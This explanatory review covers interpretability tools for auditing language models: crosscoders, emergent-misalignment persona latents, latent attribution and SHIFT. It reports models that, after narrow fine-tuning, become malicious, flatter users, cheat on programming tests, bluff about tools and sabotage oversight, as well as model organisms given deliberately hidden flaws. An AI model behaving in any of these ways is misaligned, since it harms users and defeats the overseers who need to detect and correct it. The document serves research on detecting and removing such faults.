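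Dumas and colleagues also judged a method by whether they could interpret the latents it found. OpenAI had found features linked to a harmful change by ranking an ordinary SAE's latents by how much more active they became after fine-tuning. Inspired by this, Dumas and colleagues applied latent scaling to an SAE trained on base Gemma, but they could not interpret the chat-specific latents they got. They suggest several reasons, including interference from the turn markers and a difference between the models that was too large for the method. Those latents might still have accounted for part of the chat model's behaviour, and the researchers could have used the KL test to check that without understanding them.

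## Finding what only one model has: unrelated models and narrow fine-tuning

A base model and its chat version have the same internal dimensions, so researchers can subtract one model's activations from the other's. Subtraction would be meaningless for models from different developers, because their axes don't correspond. A crosscoder can still compare such models, since it has a separate encoder and decoder for each. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Thomas Jiralerspong and Trenton Bricken report the first such comparison and introduce a crosscoder designed for it. A safety team could use this crosscoder to check an unfamiliar model against one it already knows.

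### Reserving latents for each model

The two models' activations must first be matched by the text they cover. One model may treat "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". Jiralerspong and Bricken lengthen the shorter piece until both models' pieces spell the same text, then pair the activations on each piece's last token. This worked on 99.2% of 1,000 sample texts for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B.

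The other obstacle is the BatchTopK quota's bias towards shared latents. The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) therefore sets aside part of the dictionary for each model before training. If $I_A$ and $I_B$ are the latents reserved for models A and B, and $I_S$ are the shared ones, the reconstructions are

$$\hat{x}^A = \sum_{i \in I_A \cup I_S} z_i\, d_i^A, \qquad \hat{x}^B = \sum_{i \in I_B \cup I_S} z_i\, d_i^B$$

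A latent in $I_A$ has no direction in model B, so training can't turn it into a shared latent. The main experiments used 131,072 latents, with 5% reserved for each model.

In a DFC, a zero-length direction isn't evidence that a model lacks the feature, because the researchers set that length to zero. Training can also fill the reserved latents even if the models hardly differ. Showing that a reserved latent is exclusive to one model therefore requires other evidence.

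The researchers also checked that the shared latents correspond across models. They started with directions, found without the crosscoder, that make Llama behave in an evil, flattering or hallucinating way. For each direction, they picked the ten most similar shared latents and averaged those latents' Qwen directions, weighted by similarity. Steering Qwen with this average produced similar behaviour, and the translation used no labels.

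### A test with known answers

Nobody has a true list of the features that Qwen has and Llama lacks, so Jiralerspong and Bricken built artificial activations for two imaginary models. They chose 2,048 concepts, each a random direction in a 256-dimensional space, and gave each model about 51 that the other lacked. To imitate a different architecture, they applied a random linear transformation and a shift to the second model's concepts. They counted a concept as recovered if a latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's direction.

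Over five training runs, the DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or Anthropic's earlier design, which reserves latents only for shared features. Its lead was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, which is probably true of real models. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shortest for the DFC.

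The DFC usually had more false positives too. Some of its reserved latents represented concepts that both models had, and others matched no concept at all. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this because an auditor can test a spurious candidate and discard it, but can't investigate a dangerous feature that is missing from the list. This reasoning depends on the later tests being feasible and reliable. If reviewers only have time for part of the list, the extra false positives could keep them from reaching a real fault.

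### From 13,106 latents to five

The comparison of Llama with Qwen shows how much work comes after training.

| Step | Qwen | Llama | What decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved for the model | 6,553 | 6,553 | the researchers' choice of 5% |
| Not inactive over ten million tokens | 5,929 | 5,178 | a number |
| Label score of at least 0.8 | 5,129 | 4,133 | a number based on automatic labels |
| Flagged as important for safety | 251 | 351 | a language model |
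| Relevant to political differences | 6 | 3 | the researchers |
| Clear effect under steering | 4 | 1 | the researchers, with a grader for the two main latents |

Claude Opus 4.1 labelled the latents, then used each label to try to tell ten of the latent's strongest examples from ten random ones. Its accuracy is the label score. The cut-off on this score removed 1,845 live latents whose labels predicted poorly, but the score doesn't measure whether a latent is dangerous.

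For the next step, Claude also classified each latent by whether it related to harmful content, using a list that included discrimination, censorship, deception, violence and sexual content. Most of the flagged latents concerned general safety topics. Sexual content accounted for 141 of Llama's 351 flagged latents, and violence for 60 of Qwen's 251. Several topics, such as hacking instructions and attempted jailbreaks, appeared in both models' reserved sections, although the two models refuse such requests in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken suspect that many of these latents are false positives, or that the models produce the same behaviour through different mechanisms.

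The researchers knew which political differences to look for, because earlier work had shown that a DeepSeek model refused to discuss topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Anthropic's post about the research, *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), still calls the "CCP alignment" latent they found "exactly the kind of 'unknown unknown'" that ordinary tests can miss. A better example is the latent for refusing requests for copyrighted material that they found in a second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model. They hadn't known about this difference beforehand. When they strengthened the latent, GPT-OSS-20B refused on copyright grounds to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When they suppressed it, the model attempted song lyrics but mostly invented them.

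### What steering confirmed

Qwen normally refuses to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. It gave a more truthful answer when Jiralerspong and Bricken suppressed the CCP latent, and propaganda when they strengthened it. Claude graded answers to 30 questions about China for agreement with the government. The ratings rose and fell with the steering strength, and the answers stayed coherent. The equivalent steering had almost no effect on Llama.

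In Llama, strengthening an "American exceptionalism" latent made the model claim American superiority, but suppressing it had no noticeable effect. Qwen's other three latents concerned Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. Strengthening any of them made Qwen volunteer the Chinese government's position when asked only "What's on your mind?" Latents for Falun Gong and the origins of COVID-19 had equally clear labels but no consistent effect.

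Steering also corrected Claude's label for one GPT-OSS-20B latent. Claude had described the latent as being about OpenAI in general, but strengthening it made the model identify itself as ChatGPT.

All five latents scored 5, the maximum, on a separate test of exclusivity. The researchers trained a linear map between the two models' activations, without using the crosscoder, and used it to translate each latent's direction from one model to the other. They then steered each model with its own version of the direction, and Claude rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating, so a latent scores 5 if its effect doesn't transfer at all.

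A poor translation would give the same score as a missing feature. One top-scoring latent made Llama write about floating islands, while its translation made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user", though Qwen can presumably write about islands. A random sample of other latents with the top score included ones for hiking trails, leap years and Django, a web framework. Jiralerspong and Bricken limit their claim to how a model represents a concept, and don't say that the other model lacks the concept.

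### How often the features came back

Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five DFCs on Llama and Qwen. Three reserved 5% of the latents for each model and started from different random points, and the other two reserved 3% and 1%. CCP alignment appeared in all five runs and American exceptionalism in four. Chinese lending appeared in three, Hong Kong and Taiwan in two each, and Falun Gong and COVID-19 in one each.

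These counts depend on the latents' labels, because the published comparison of the runs includes no steering results and no measure of how similar the directions were. The labels counted as CCP alignment include one about the communist governments of China and North Korea and another about authoritarian governments in general. By that standard, the ordinary crosscoder also found CCP alignment, though the latent ranked only 1,898th by relative norm, and a reviewer reading from the top might never have reached it. The five successes are good evidence that a latent about repressive governments reliably appears, but weaker evidence that each run found a latent with the same control over Qwen's answers.

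### Comparing a model with its own update

Developers would often want to compare a model with its previous version. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o sycophantic, or too ready to flatter and agree with users. Anthropic suggests that comparing the versions before and after the update with a tool like the DFC might have revealed the change before release. This is speculation because nobody has published such a test on GPT-4o, and the researchers had not yet tried the method on frontier models.

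The DFC may also be the wrong tool for this job. In early trials on base and fine-tuned models, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", which appear to be the matching exclusive latents that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had seen. Even if the DFC found a latent for flattery, the filter might miss it. Claude's list of harms included manipulation but not flattery, so a latent labelled "praise for the user's ideas" could have passed as harmless.

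Narrow fine-tuning poses a further problem, because it may shift the activations only slightly and on few tokens. A latent that captures the shift then does little to lower the reconstruction error, so training has little reason to learn it. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Aly Kassem and colleagues add a loss for the shift itself:

$$L_\Delta = \Big\| (x^{\text{ft}} - x^{\text{base}}) - \sum_{i \in R} z_i\,(d_i^{\text{ft}} - d_i^{\text{base}}) \Big\|^2$$

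Here "ft" marks the fine-tuned model and $R$ is the set of reserved latents, which make up 80% of the dictionary. Shared latents can't contribute to the sum, so only reserved latents can account for the shift. Reserved latents also have a separate, smaller limit on how many can be active.

Suppose fine-tuning moves the activations by 1.0 along some direction, and a reserved latent with a strength of 2 writes along that direction in both models. If the vectors it writes with have lengths of 0.5 in the fine-tuned model and 0.1 in the base model, it predicts a shift of 2 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.8, leaving a loss of 0.2² = 0.04. If both lengths were 0.5, it would predict no shift, leaving a loss of 1. Training therefore makes the two lengths differ where the models differ. Unlike in a DFC, each reserved latent keeps a direction in both models, so its relative norm is still informative.

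Kassem and colleagues also chose texts likely to reveal a difference. They had each model answer 100,000 general prompts, then ran both models on all the answers. The fine-tuned model's answers should contain more traces of its new behaviour than web pages do. After training, the researchers ranked the reserved latents by relative norm and kept the top three, without using labels.

### Ten model organisms

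A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a known flaw. Kassem and colleagues used ten of them:

- Two had learned false facts, one about baking cakes and the other about a vote on abortion in Kansas.
- One gave hints about the word "gold" but concealed the word itself.
- One had picked up a liking for cats from training on number sequences.
- Six had learned bad advice on money, medicine or extreme sports, which can cause wider misbehaviour.

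The Delta-Crosscoder recovered a relevant latent in all ten. Anthropic's design with reserved shared latents did so in six, and BatchTopK crosscoders did so in four or five (for one version, the paper lists five but gives the total as four). The comparison did not include the DFC.

A method succeeded on an organism if steering with one of its latents changed the behaviour and the examples that activated that latent most strongly fit the known flaw. For the false facts, steering alone was convincing. For example, strengthening the cake latent made even the base model agree that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, a claim it normally denied.

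For two other organisms, much of the evidence came from reading the examples that activated the latents. In the "gold" model, strengthening one latent produced riddles and strengthening another produced caution, but neither made the model say "gold". The researchers found the word in the examples that activated the riddle latent most strongly. The cat latent had weak and inconsistent effects on general prompts. Its effect was clearer when the researchers asked about a favourite animal, a question they already knew to ask. The examples that activated it most strongly contained cats and number sequences.

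In another blind test, Kassem and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a latent's five strongest examples and two steered answers, then had it guess the purpose of the fine-tuning. They compared its scores with the best published scores for the Activation Difference Lens, in which a language model reads the average difference in activations and questions the suspect model over several rounds. The two methods did about equally well on the false facts and the bad advice, and both got full marks on "gold". The lens did better on cats, where follow-up questions help.

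The crosscoder's training data normally included each organism's fine-tuning data where available. An outside auditor might not have that data, but leaving it out made no clear difference in the two settings the researchers tried. They also compared two identical copies of Llama and found no false differences, since all the relative norms stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal lengths. A harder check would compare a model before and after harmless fine-tuning, which creates real differences that don't matter.

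The organisms may be too easy a test. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument by the lens's creators that narrowly fine-tuned models are unrealistically easy to detect. The lens did worse when the fine-tuning data was mixed with unrelated text. Diff Mining did better than the lens at every mixture tested, up to two parts unrelated text to one part fine-tuning data. The method doesn't use a dictionary. At each position in ordinary text, it lists the tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most, then counts how often each token makes the list. The results are words or parts of words, so an auditor gets readable clues without labelling anything. Kocher and colleagues used the lens as their baseline, so it is unclear how the Delta-Crosscoder would compare.

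### Shortening the list

The Delta-Crosscoder's latents need little triage, because narrow fine-tuning concentrates its effects in one or two of them and ranking by relative norm puts those near the top. The comparison of Llama with Qwen left 9,262 live latents with usable labels. Reading each one's examples for a minute would take 154 hours, or about four working weeks. Ranking by relative norm can't shorten that list, because the value is the same for every latent reserved for a given model.

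More reference models might help. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a dictionary trained on four models. Researchers can add a fifth by fitting only a new decoder. A latent that is unusually strong in the fifth model compared with all four is a better candidate for a feature unique to that model than one found by comparison with a single model. But the latents were learned from the four reference models, so there may be no latent for a feature that only the fifth model has.

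Researchers usually shorten the list by using the latents' names. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared models' answers by relabelling the top 200 latents and asking a language model which differences were most significant and interesting. This method found larger differences than having a language model compare the answers directly. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found that an improved version of the direct comparison did about as well as the SAE method and typically described more abstract differences. If a language model chooses latents by their descriptions, the latents may add little to a comparison of written answers. The case for using them is stronger when the sampled answers never show the behaviour.

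Latents could be ranked by the size of their effect under steering without being named. A computer could strengthen each latent in proportion to its largest normal activation, measure how far the model's predictions move, and send the latents with the largest effects to a reviewer. With three prompts and eleven strengths, as in the exclusivity test, the 11,107 live latents would need about 367,000 short answers. Automatic labelling already took roughly 500,000 queries to Claude per experiment, so the amount of computation is not the main objection.

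The main objection is that a large effect isn't necessarily harmful. The floating-islands latent took over Llama's answers completely, and strong steering often made the models repeat themselves whatever the latent represented. A small effect doesn't show that a latent is harmless either, since a ranking based on general prompts would have put the cat latent low.

Effect size is more useful when the list of latents is short. In most of the ten organisms, only the highest-ranked of the three latents had a consistent effect, so steering could rule out the other two. For a long list, an auditor could score the steered answers for a particular harm rather than for how much they changed. Latents for Django and hiking trails would then rank lower, but someone would first have to describe the harm.

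## Choosing features by rank and steering them: emergent misalignment

OpenAI had a description of the harm to work with when it studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad examples from one narrow area makes it malicious in general. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the data framed as educational. Because the code in the second control was still insecure, the result suggests that the apparent motive matters.

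OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance. When a user asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the model's first three ideas were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, the full paper behind that summary, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the latents responsible. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and mathematics, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning on wrong answers in any subject caused broad misalignment, and subtle errors caused slightly more of it than obvious ones. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers.

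They measured misalignment with 44 prompts, such as one asking what the model would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o rated how evil each answer was from 1 to 5, and the misalignment score is the percentage of answers rated 4 or 5. Under the grading instructions, endorsing crimes or wanting to harm people counts as evil, but merely strange opinions do not. Garbled or off-topic answers count as incoherent.

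### From two million latents to ten

The search went as follows:

1. Train an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of the base model behind GPT-4o.
2. Run GPT-4o on the 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning, and average each latent's strength over the tokens.
3. Rank the latents by how much their averages rose, and keep the top 1,000.
4. Steer the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 at one fixed strength, have the grader score the answers, and keep the 40 latents that cause the most misalignment.
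5. Try each of the 40 at fifteen strengths, use the strongest setting that leaves at most 10% of answers incoherent, and keep the ten latents with the largest effects.
6. Steer the misaligned models away from each of the ten, to check that misalignment falls.
7. Read texts that activate the ten latents, and name them.

For step 3, Wang and colleagues averaged the rise over nine misaligned models, eight trained on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code. They ranked the latents by this average and identified each by its rank, so latent #10 has the tenth-largest average rise.

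The final ten latents ranked 10, 31, 55, 89, 249, 269, 274, 340, 401 and 573 by how much they rose. The top nine were not among them, and stopping at the top 100 would have missed six. The ranking was still essential because, with one answer per prompt, steering with every latent in the dictionary would take about 92 million answers, while testing 1,000 takes 44,000.

### What latent #10 does

Latent #10 had the strongest effect. When Wang and colleagues steered the original GPT-4o towards it and prompted the model to make one wish, its answer was unlimited control over everyone's lives. Steering in the opposite direction almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but reduced it less in the model trained on bad legal advice. OpenAI concedes that adding a single direction can be a "blunt instrument", and that the steered answers were sometimes incoherent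 or ended abruptly.

Steering one latent can have a large effect on open models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. They also fine-tuned each model on good advice and steered these well-behaved versions, again allowing at most 10% incoherence. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to eight open-ended questions.

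| Model | Steered with its strongest latent | Fine-tuned on the worst of the three subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 16.3% | 26.7% |

In both Gemma models, a single latent caused more misalignment than the harmful training did. The paper's summary gives lower fine-tuning figures for Llama and Qwen, but these don't match its results for individual subjects.

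The rise in latent #10 also perfectly separated the misaligned versions of GPT-4o from the well-behaved ones, and its average on a single prompt was often enough to tell them apart. The researchers had picked the latent using some of the same misaligned models, which makes this result less impressive. Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, found a less clean separation in Llama. The ten relevant latents they picked all rose more after training on bad medical advice than on good advice, but they rose surprisingly far after the good advice too.

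Better evidence comes from two cases in which latent #10 became more active while the misalignment score was still zero. In the first, Wang and colleagues mixed wrong answers into otherwise correct training data. The latent was noticeably more active when only 5% of the data was bad, but the score didn't rise until 25% was bad for health advice and 75% for code. In the second, they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming solutions that cheated on their tests. This model also scored zero, but it had become more deceptive in other ways, such as being more likely to answer confidently when it needed a tool it didn't have.

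A developer who monitored only latent #10 would have missed some misaligned replies. Fine-tuning on human-written answers, even correct ones, soon produced a mixture of incoherent and misaligned replies, with little change in the latent. Wang and colleagues suspect a different cause in this case, because correct and incorrect human answers had similar effects and the misaligned replies were less clearly malicious.

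Removing emergent misalignment took little training. About 120 examples of secure code lowered the insecure-code model's misalignment score to 0.1%, which was one ambiguous answer. A similar amount of correct health advice lowered it to 0.5%. But after the health advice, latent #10 was still above its original level, and the model wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. The latent may have reflected a remaining fault that barely affected the misalignment score.

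### What the names added

None of these measurements depended on naming latent #10. The paper calls it "toxic persona", and OpenAI's summary calls it "misaligned persona". In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally dubious people, such as a fighter pilot joking about the civilians he had shot at. In chats, it activates on jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character without rules. Its peak activation distinguished these jailbreaks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. Several of the other nine latents were related to sarcasm, including sarcastic advice and sarcastic characters in fiction.

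The researchers based their explanation on these texts. During pre-training, the first stage of training, a model learns from a huge amount of text to imitate many kinds of people, including malicious ones. When the model is then trained on wrong advice, imitating a malicious person lowers the loss because it makes wrong advice more likely. The model also adopts the rest of that person's behaviour.

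Wang and colleagues tested part of this explanation by steering the original GPT-4o towards latent #10, without fine-tuning, and measuring its loss on each dataset. The loss fell on every dataset of incorrect advice and rose on almost every dataset of correct advice. A developer could use this method to screen data before training on it. The explanation suggested the test, but the calculation needs only the latent's direction, so the screening would work just as well if the explanation were wrong.

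The "persona" label for latent #10 may well be wrong, at least in part. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* reports that models trained on insecure code answer very differently from base models playing toxic characters. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (2026) offers an explanation without characters, in which features tied to the data that causes misalignment lie unusually close to features for harmful behaviour, so strengthening the first set can also strengthen the second. Removing the training examples closest to the harmful features cut misalignment by 34.5%, which was better than removing examples chosen by a language model. If this account is right, "persona" is a poor name, but steering with the latent still has the same effect.

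### The latents that fell most

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reported on the other end of the ranking, where the latent whose activation fell most is #-1, the next is #-2, and so on. The researchers used the same procedure, except that they steered the misaligned models towards each of the bottom 1,000 latents to see whether restoring what fine-tuning had suppressed would realign the models.

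Restoring latent #-1 worked best, bringing both the misalignment and incoherence scores below 1% in every misaligned model. All the other latents that repaired the models made them less coherent. Suppressing many of the best repair latents did little to make the original GPT-4o malicious, whereas latents such as #10 could both cause and reduce misalignment. OpenAI therefore describes the latents suppressed in the misaligned models as protective features and the strengthened ones as active drivers.

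Vetter and colleagues found that the same kind of repair works in open models. After medical training, restoring a Gemma 2 latent labelled "Polite uncertainty markers" reduced misaligned answers from 27.5% to 1.25%.

Latent #-1 is an example of how much a name can depend on which evidence one examines. On web pages, it is most active on practical explanations, and a language model described it as "instructional explanatory content". In chats, it is most active at the end of the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and no other latent in the dictionary is as active there. Strengthening it makes answers clear and practical, and suppressing it makes them more whimsical. OpenAI combined these observations to choose the name "assistant persona".

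An auditor with only the first description would have had little reason to think the latent could undo misalignment. Other latents among the ten best at repairing the models had even less promising labels, such as "sad news" and "quotes in official announcements". The researchers found them by steering with all 1,000 latents before interpreting any.

### Latent attribution

Ranking by activation requires a well-behaved version of the model for comparison, and the latents that change most may be unrelated to the bad behaviour. The method in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) requires only the misbehaving model. It takes prompts to which the model sometimes responds badly and sometimes well, and estimates how much each latent contributed to the difference.

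Let $a_t$ be the activations at token $t$ of the prompt, $\bar{a}$ the average activations over many other prompts, and $d_i$ a latent's direction, with length one. The loss $L$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a particular completion, so it is lower when the completion is more likely. If the researchers move the activations along $d_i$ to their average value, the loss changes by

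$$\Delta L_{i,t} = L\big(a_t + [(\bar{a} - a_t) \cdot d_i]\, d_i\big) - L(a_t)$$

A positive result means the latent was making the completion more likely. But computing this exactly requires running the model separately for every latent, which is too slow for a dictionary of two million latents.

The shortcut is to treat the loss as a straight line over the distance moved. The gradient $g_t$ contains the slope of the loss with respect to every activation, so the slope along the latent's direction is $g_t \cdot d_i$. The distance moved is $(\bar{a} - a_t) \cdot d_i$. Multiplying the slope by the distance gives the estimated change in loss:

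$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

One forward pass and one backward pass through the model give the gradient at every token, and each latent then needs only a little arithmetic.

Many latents make both completions more likely, for example by keeping the answer in English. To cancel them out, Dupre la Tour and Mossing subtract the estimate for the good completion $C'$ from the estimate for the bad completion $C$, then average over tokens and prompts:

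$$\Delta_i = \mathrm{mean}\big[\delta_{i,t}(C) - \delta_{i,t}(C')\big]$$

The two completions follow the same prompt, so their activations at the prompt's tokens are identical and only the slopes differ. Here are three invented latents at one token.

| Latent | Activation above average | Slope for bad completion | Slope for good completion | δ, bad | δ, good | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
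| H | 2.0 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 1.0 | −0.6 | 1.6 |
| J | 3.0 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| K | 0.1 | −2.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.05 | 0.25 |

J is the most active and contributes most to the bad completion, but it contributes just as much to the good one. K has the steepest slope, so steering with it might be very effective, but it is barely active and can't have done much on this prompt. H ranks first because it is active and contributes more to the bad completion than to the good one.

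The straight-line estimate can be badly wrong when the slope changes along the way. Suppose the probability of a completion is $1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the activation along the latent's direction, and removing the latent would move $s$ from 5 to 0. The probability would fall from 99.3% to 50%, which raises the loss by 0.69. But the loss curve is almost flat at $s = 5$, with a slope of −0.0067, so the estimated increase is only 5 × 0.0067 = 0.03, and the method would give a low score to a latent with a large effect. Averaging the slope over several points between 5 and 0 would correct most of this error but require more runs.

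### One latent behind two faults

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried the method on two models. The first had become misaligned after training on inaccurate health information, and they collected 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned completions from it. The second sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, and they collected 148 pairs from it. For each model, they took the 100 latents with the largest attribution differences and the 100 whose activations differed most from those in a separate, well-behaved model. They then steered with all of these latents and had GPT-5 grade the results.

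In both cases, more of the latents chosen by attribution could worsen or reduce the behaviour, and their average effect was larger, than for latents chosen by change in activation. This is expected because attribution is meant to find causes of the bad completions, while activations can change for other reasons. The advantage should be greater after ordinary, broad training, when many latents change for harmless reasons, but neither experiment tested this.

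The same latent ranked first in both case studies. It also had the strongest effect of all the tested latents on both behaviours, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. Agreeing too readily with a user and wanting to enslave people seem unrelated, so people would have been unlikely to look for a shared cause.

The feature's name again depended on whether it was based on the activating texts or the steered answers. GPT-5 described the activating texts as political argument and emotional public commentary, and the steered answers as "provocative, aggressive, and incendiary". The researchers named the feature "provocative". Anyone searching the labels based on activating texts for flattery or malice would probably have missed it.

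### Choosing by label

Labels can still save time when there isn't enough computing power to steer with every candidate. Vetter and colleagues took the 200 latents that rose most in each of the four models and chose 126 in total whose labels seemed related to safety or to jailbreaks, manipulation, sarcasm or similar themes. Steering with 25 of these caused misalignment. A latent's rank did not correlate with its effect.

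As a check, they steered three of the models with 50 latents chosen at random from the same top-ranked group. The table gives the average, across latents, of the highest misalignment rate each one produced with incoherence limited to 10%.

| Model | Chosen by label | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

The labels clearly helped, and the near-zero results for random latents suggest that the labels missed few strong causes of misalignment in that group. The check did not cover the latents whose activation fell during fine-tuning, among which the ones labelled "explanatory content" and "sad news" mattered. A description of malice is probably easier to recognise than a description of whatever normally prevents it.

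Vetter and colleagues also asked what kind of text these features come from. They used a million web pages from an open collection as a stand-in for the four models' training data, which is not public, and ranked the pages by how strongly each of 23 latents that could cause misalignment was active on them. The top pages were often about villains, coercion and domination, and many were blogs, opinion pieces or fan pages about fictional characters. For latents related to sarcasm, the pages shared a mocking tone but covered very different subjects, so a filter based on topics would miss many of them.

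Fine-tuning a model on a latent's top 1,000 pages made that latent more active in 21 of 23 cases. But human-written pages did not reliably make the models misaligned, even after the researchers cleaned them up and added matching prompts. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, with 32% of answers incoherent. Fine-tuning on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote using the same pages as inspiration produced a rate of up to 10.4% in Gemma 3, with 9.6% of answers incoherent. The rate reached only 4.0% with questions and answers inspired by random pages.

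The content therefore matters, but so does something about the model-written versions, which could be their format or their wording. The experiment can't separate the two. It also can't show that the four models learned these features from such pages, since nobody removed the pages from a model's pre-training data and checked whether the features still formed.

### Behaviours nobody has described

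The researchers could wait so long to name the latents because they had already defined the behaviour. Wang and colleagues used 44 prompts likely to bring out malice and a grader with a written definition of evil. Latent attribution requires the definition even earlier, because someone must sort the completions into good and bad before the method can rank the latents.

The latents found depend on how misalignment is defined. Wang and colleagues repeated the search on the GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tests, using measures of deception and of sabotaging human oversight. The latent that most increased sabotage was active on descriptions of crimes. A latent active on conversations in which someone lies ranked second at making the model bluff about missing tools. Latent #10 did not increase this bluffing.

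Wang and colleagues also tested how much of the original search would work without a description. They ranked the latents again, using 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset instead of the 44 prompts. The four strongest latents for steering still ranked between 45th and 73rd, four of the others ranked between 316th and 795th, and two dropped out of the top 1,000. A developer who didn't know what was wrong could therefore have found most of the important latents in the top 1,000.

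However, the next step, steering, would have had no known behaviour to score. Wang and colleagues suggest that an auditor could read the texts behind each latent on the list, but this would bring back the labels. They leave open whether steering could work without a known behaviour. They also point out that their case was easy because the misbehaviour was common and obvious, and came from a short, narrow round of training that changed little else.

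Attribution is less suited to unknown behaviours because it requires a set of bad completions, and anyone who has collected such a set already knows about the problem. Ordinary testing would be unlikely to yield even 35 pairs from a model that misbehaved once in a million answers, or only in response to a secret trigger.

A developer can also keep monitoring a latent from an earlier investigation. This worked to some extent for the model that cheated on its tests, since the activation of latent #10 rose even though the model scored zero for misalignment. The latent usefully warned of deceptive behaviour that nobody had chosen it to detect, including bluffing about tools, which it doesn't seem to cause.

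## Removing features with and without reading them first

OpenAI's search relied on a grader to score what each latent did. Sometimes a developer can't get such a score because the available data doesn't distinguish the behaviour they want from the behaviour they want to remove. They can then either read the latents and ablate any that look irrelevant to the task, or use a rule to choose which ones to ablate without reading them first.

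### A classifier that learned gender instead of profession

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced the reading approach in *Sparse Feature Circuits* as SHIFT (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). They tested it on Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could label every example correctly by learning either profession or gender. The test set contained equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

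The classifier was a simple linear one that used the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small open language model. On the test set, its answers matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and their gender 87.4% of the time, so it had mostly learned gender. The researchers then repaired it in four steps:

1. Estimate how much each latent contributes to the classifier's accuracy on the biased training set, and keep the largest contributors. This left 67 latents. The estimate works like latent attribution, but averages the slope over ten points.
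2. Read each of the 67. A person looked at the texts on which the latent was strongest and the tokens whose probabilities changed most when it was ablated, and judged 55 latents irrelevant to profession. Some of these promoted words associated with women in women's biographies.
3. Ablate the 55.
4. Optionally, train the classifier again on the same biased data with the ablations in place.

The second step is difficult because "professor" and "man" are the same label in the biased data, so any statistic computed from those labels comes out the same for both. A latent for "he" and a latent for academic publications can both contribute heavily, and nothing in the data shows that only one of them should stay. In SHIFT, a person who knows what a professor is has to supply that information.

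The researchers later repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B, where the first step left 46 latents and the reader rejected 43. They also added a control that ablated the same number of random latents. In the table, "worst group" is the classifier's lowest accuracy among the four groups. The ideal figure for gender is 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing.

| What was ablated | Pythia: profession | Gender | Worst group | Gemma: profession | Gender | Worst group |
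|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random latents | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Latents a person rejected | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Latents ranked by effect on gender | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Neurons ranked by effect on gender | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
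| Nothing, but trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

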